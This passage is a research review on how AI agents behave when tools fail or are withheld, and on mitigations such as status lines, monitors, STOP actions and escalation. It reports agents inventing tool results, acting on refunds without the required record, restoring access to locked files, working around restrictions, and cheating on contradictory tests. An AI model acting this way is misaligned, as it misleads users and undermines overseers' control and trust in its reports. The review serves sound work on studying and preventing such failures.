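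Much of this came from the harness, which let a model write an action and a final answer in the same response. When a model did so, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the action, so the answer could only contain what the model expected the tool to return. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and an answer together.

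The same model can behave quite differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% through a standard tool-calling interface. A builder can prevent the problem by making the model stop writing as soon as it requests an action.

Gurram's finding is a good reason to distrust fabrication rates from a single harness, but it doesn't explain the results on failed tools. Sethi and colleagues forced the model to call the tool, so it saw the result before it answered. Kaynar and colleagues used the same harness in every condition, yet wrong answers fell by more than half when the tool returned a refusal instead of partial data.

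### Acting without the evidence

An agent that can change things may also act on information it never received. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to refund a duplicate charge. The agent should first check that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right.

The researchers took 43 tasks that each required one action and made a decisive record unavailable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each still acted in 23 of them, and GLM-5.2 in 20. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points more often when they could retrieve the record. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it had called the affected tool at some point, so it usually knew where to look.

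An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory, the number of actions fell to between six and ten, perhaps because the claim drew attention to the missing record. The agents were right to be suspicious, since the record was still unavailable.

The warning's failure fits the MetaAct results, where written advice barely changed agents' behavior but an enforced constraint changed it. A harness could block the refund until the agent has retrieved the required record. Lin and colleagues didn't test such a block, but execution was rarely the problem in their main experiment. Once agents had all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness completed single actions correctly at least 93% of the time.

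### Failed tools and withheld tools

When a builder removes a tool, the model gets no error message and has to notice from the tool list that something is missing. The right response can also differ from the response to a broken tool. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), an agent whose tool breaks should find the working substitute provided under another name, while an agent missing a critical tool should decline because no valid plan exists.

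In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize that a task is impossible without the missing tools. They first had three strong models solve tasks from four public benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run of a task had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and agreed that 94.7% of those were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and could answer STOP.

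| Model | Carried on with impossible tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

Models that solved more of the original tasks weren't better at recognising impossible ones, so a builder can't judge from success rates how an agent will handle a shorter tool list. In the invented office example, cutting the list to five tools left 300 of 1,000 requests without the tool they needed. At these rates, GPT-5.5 would attempt about 70 of those requests anyway, and Qwen3.5-9B about 220.

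A model that carries on instead of answering STOP is not necessarily fabricating. Some models suggested other services the user could try, which is honest and may be useful. A model can also call the missing tool anyway, as the smallest Nemotron did in the coding tests. But when Cheng and colleagues read 100 of the runs in which the model carried on, 91 had a final answer given without using any required tool. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. They describe these runs as correct completions, but their counts match the total number of runs in which the model carried on, so it is unclear how many answers were right.

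The results on failed tools apply only partly to missing tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash was always honest after an explicit error, but a missing tool produces no error. In that respect, a missing tool is closer to a silent failure, although an agent can check its tool list before starting.

Cheng and colleagues also didn't tell the models that anyone had withheld a tool on purpose, so their test is weak evidence of whether agents respect a deliberate restriction. Kaynar and colleagues came closer to testing this with locked files. Agents usually reported the locked files honestly, but the harness also prevented them from restoring their own access. When the researchers lifted this block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the locked-file tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Restoring access was a legitimate repair in the test, but on a company's computers it could override someone's decision to lock the file.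 Agents may therefore sometimes report an obstacle honestly only because they have no way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction.

### Clear errors and a way to say "failed"

The simplest protection is an error message that identifies what went wrong. Sethi and colleagues suggest using software to make silent failures explicit before the model sees them. They didn't test this, but Kaynar and colleagues' comparison of partial data with a refusal suggests it would work. For example, a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records should indicate that the results are incomplete.

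Sethi and colleagues tested a prompt that required the model to begin its answer with a status line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED. The prompt also listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When the prompt told the model to check the result but didn't give it a FAILED option, 4.5% or 6.5% of responses were dishonest, depending on the wording. Adding the status line to the three frameworks' own prompts also helped, but between 3.6% and 6.1% of responses were still dishonest.

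Ordinary software can read the status line and warn the user. When the model wrote FAILED, its answer was honest more than 99% of the time, but it fabricated nearly half the time when it left the line out, so a missing line is also a reason to warn the user. Every tool call in this benchmark fails, so the test can't show how often the model would write FAILED after a good result.

A general instruction to be honest helps less. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data, the rate didn't fall at all, because agents can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

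A monitor that checked answers against the tools' results did better. It combined ordinary code with a stronger model, and could send an answer back for one revision. Wrong answers fell to 10.8%, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But it also helped little with partial data, where wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with everything the agent received, so the monitor has no mismatch to catch, and fixing the tool is the better remedy.

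### A "cannot complete" action

An agent also needs a way to end a task it can't do. InData's agents could give up, and Cheng and colleagues' models could answer STOP, but both often carried on anyway, so offering the option isn't enough.

Planning first helped much more. Cheng and colleagues had one model list the steps and abilities a task required before another model made any tool calls. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it planned for another model, the rate was between 2.6% and 4.1%. Other planners did less well, with rates of up to 19.6%. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so they don't show how often a planner would reject tasks the agent could have done.

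Stopping early saves money as well. Runs that carried on used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

The action should also let an agent hand over the work it has finished. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests when agents should hold back, a user asks an agent to copy a file into an archive and then permanently delete everything in the working folder. The agent should make the copy but refuse to delete the folder's contents without confirmation. An agent that could only accept or reject the whole request would have to either delete the files unconfirmed or skip the copy.

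### A route to a person

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could flag a task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell slightly.

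Instructions alone were less dependable. Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain when a test was faulty cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but similar instructions cut it only from 66% to 54% on tasks in large projects.

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting what the agents could do. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to check their work. Letting agents read the tests but not change them was the better compromise, because it restored ordinary performance and still prevented some of the cheating.

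Tests like these may exaggerate how often agents cheat in normal use. *CheatBench* (2026) notes that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what the user expects. In its chess test, cheating fell sharply after the researchers changed one sentence of the instructions.

A second experiment supports giving agents a way to report problems. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a study by Gomez that measured how often eight models gamed a task instead of doing it properly. The rate fell from 23.6% to 15.0% with a structured way to report problems, to 9.7% with a written policy against gaming, and to 5.3% with both. If each measure had cut the rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined rate would have been about 6.2%, so they seem to work well together. Gomez found no detectable loss in completed tasks, and agents that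 reported a defect diagnosed it correctly 99.4% of the time.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the choice between acting and asking a person as weighing that person's time against the risk of a wrong decision, much like the paid check in Langlois and Miceli's model. This works only if the agent judges its own reliability well. Overconfident models make decisions they should hand to a person, and underconfident ones ask about decisions they could handle. A builder can instead base the choice on records of how often the model was right on similar requests.
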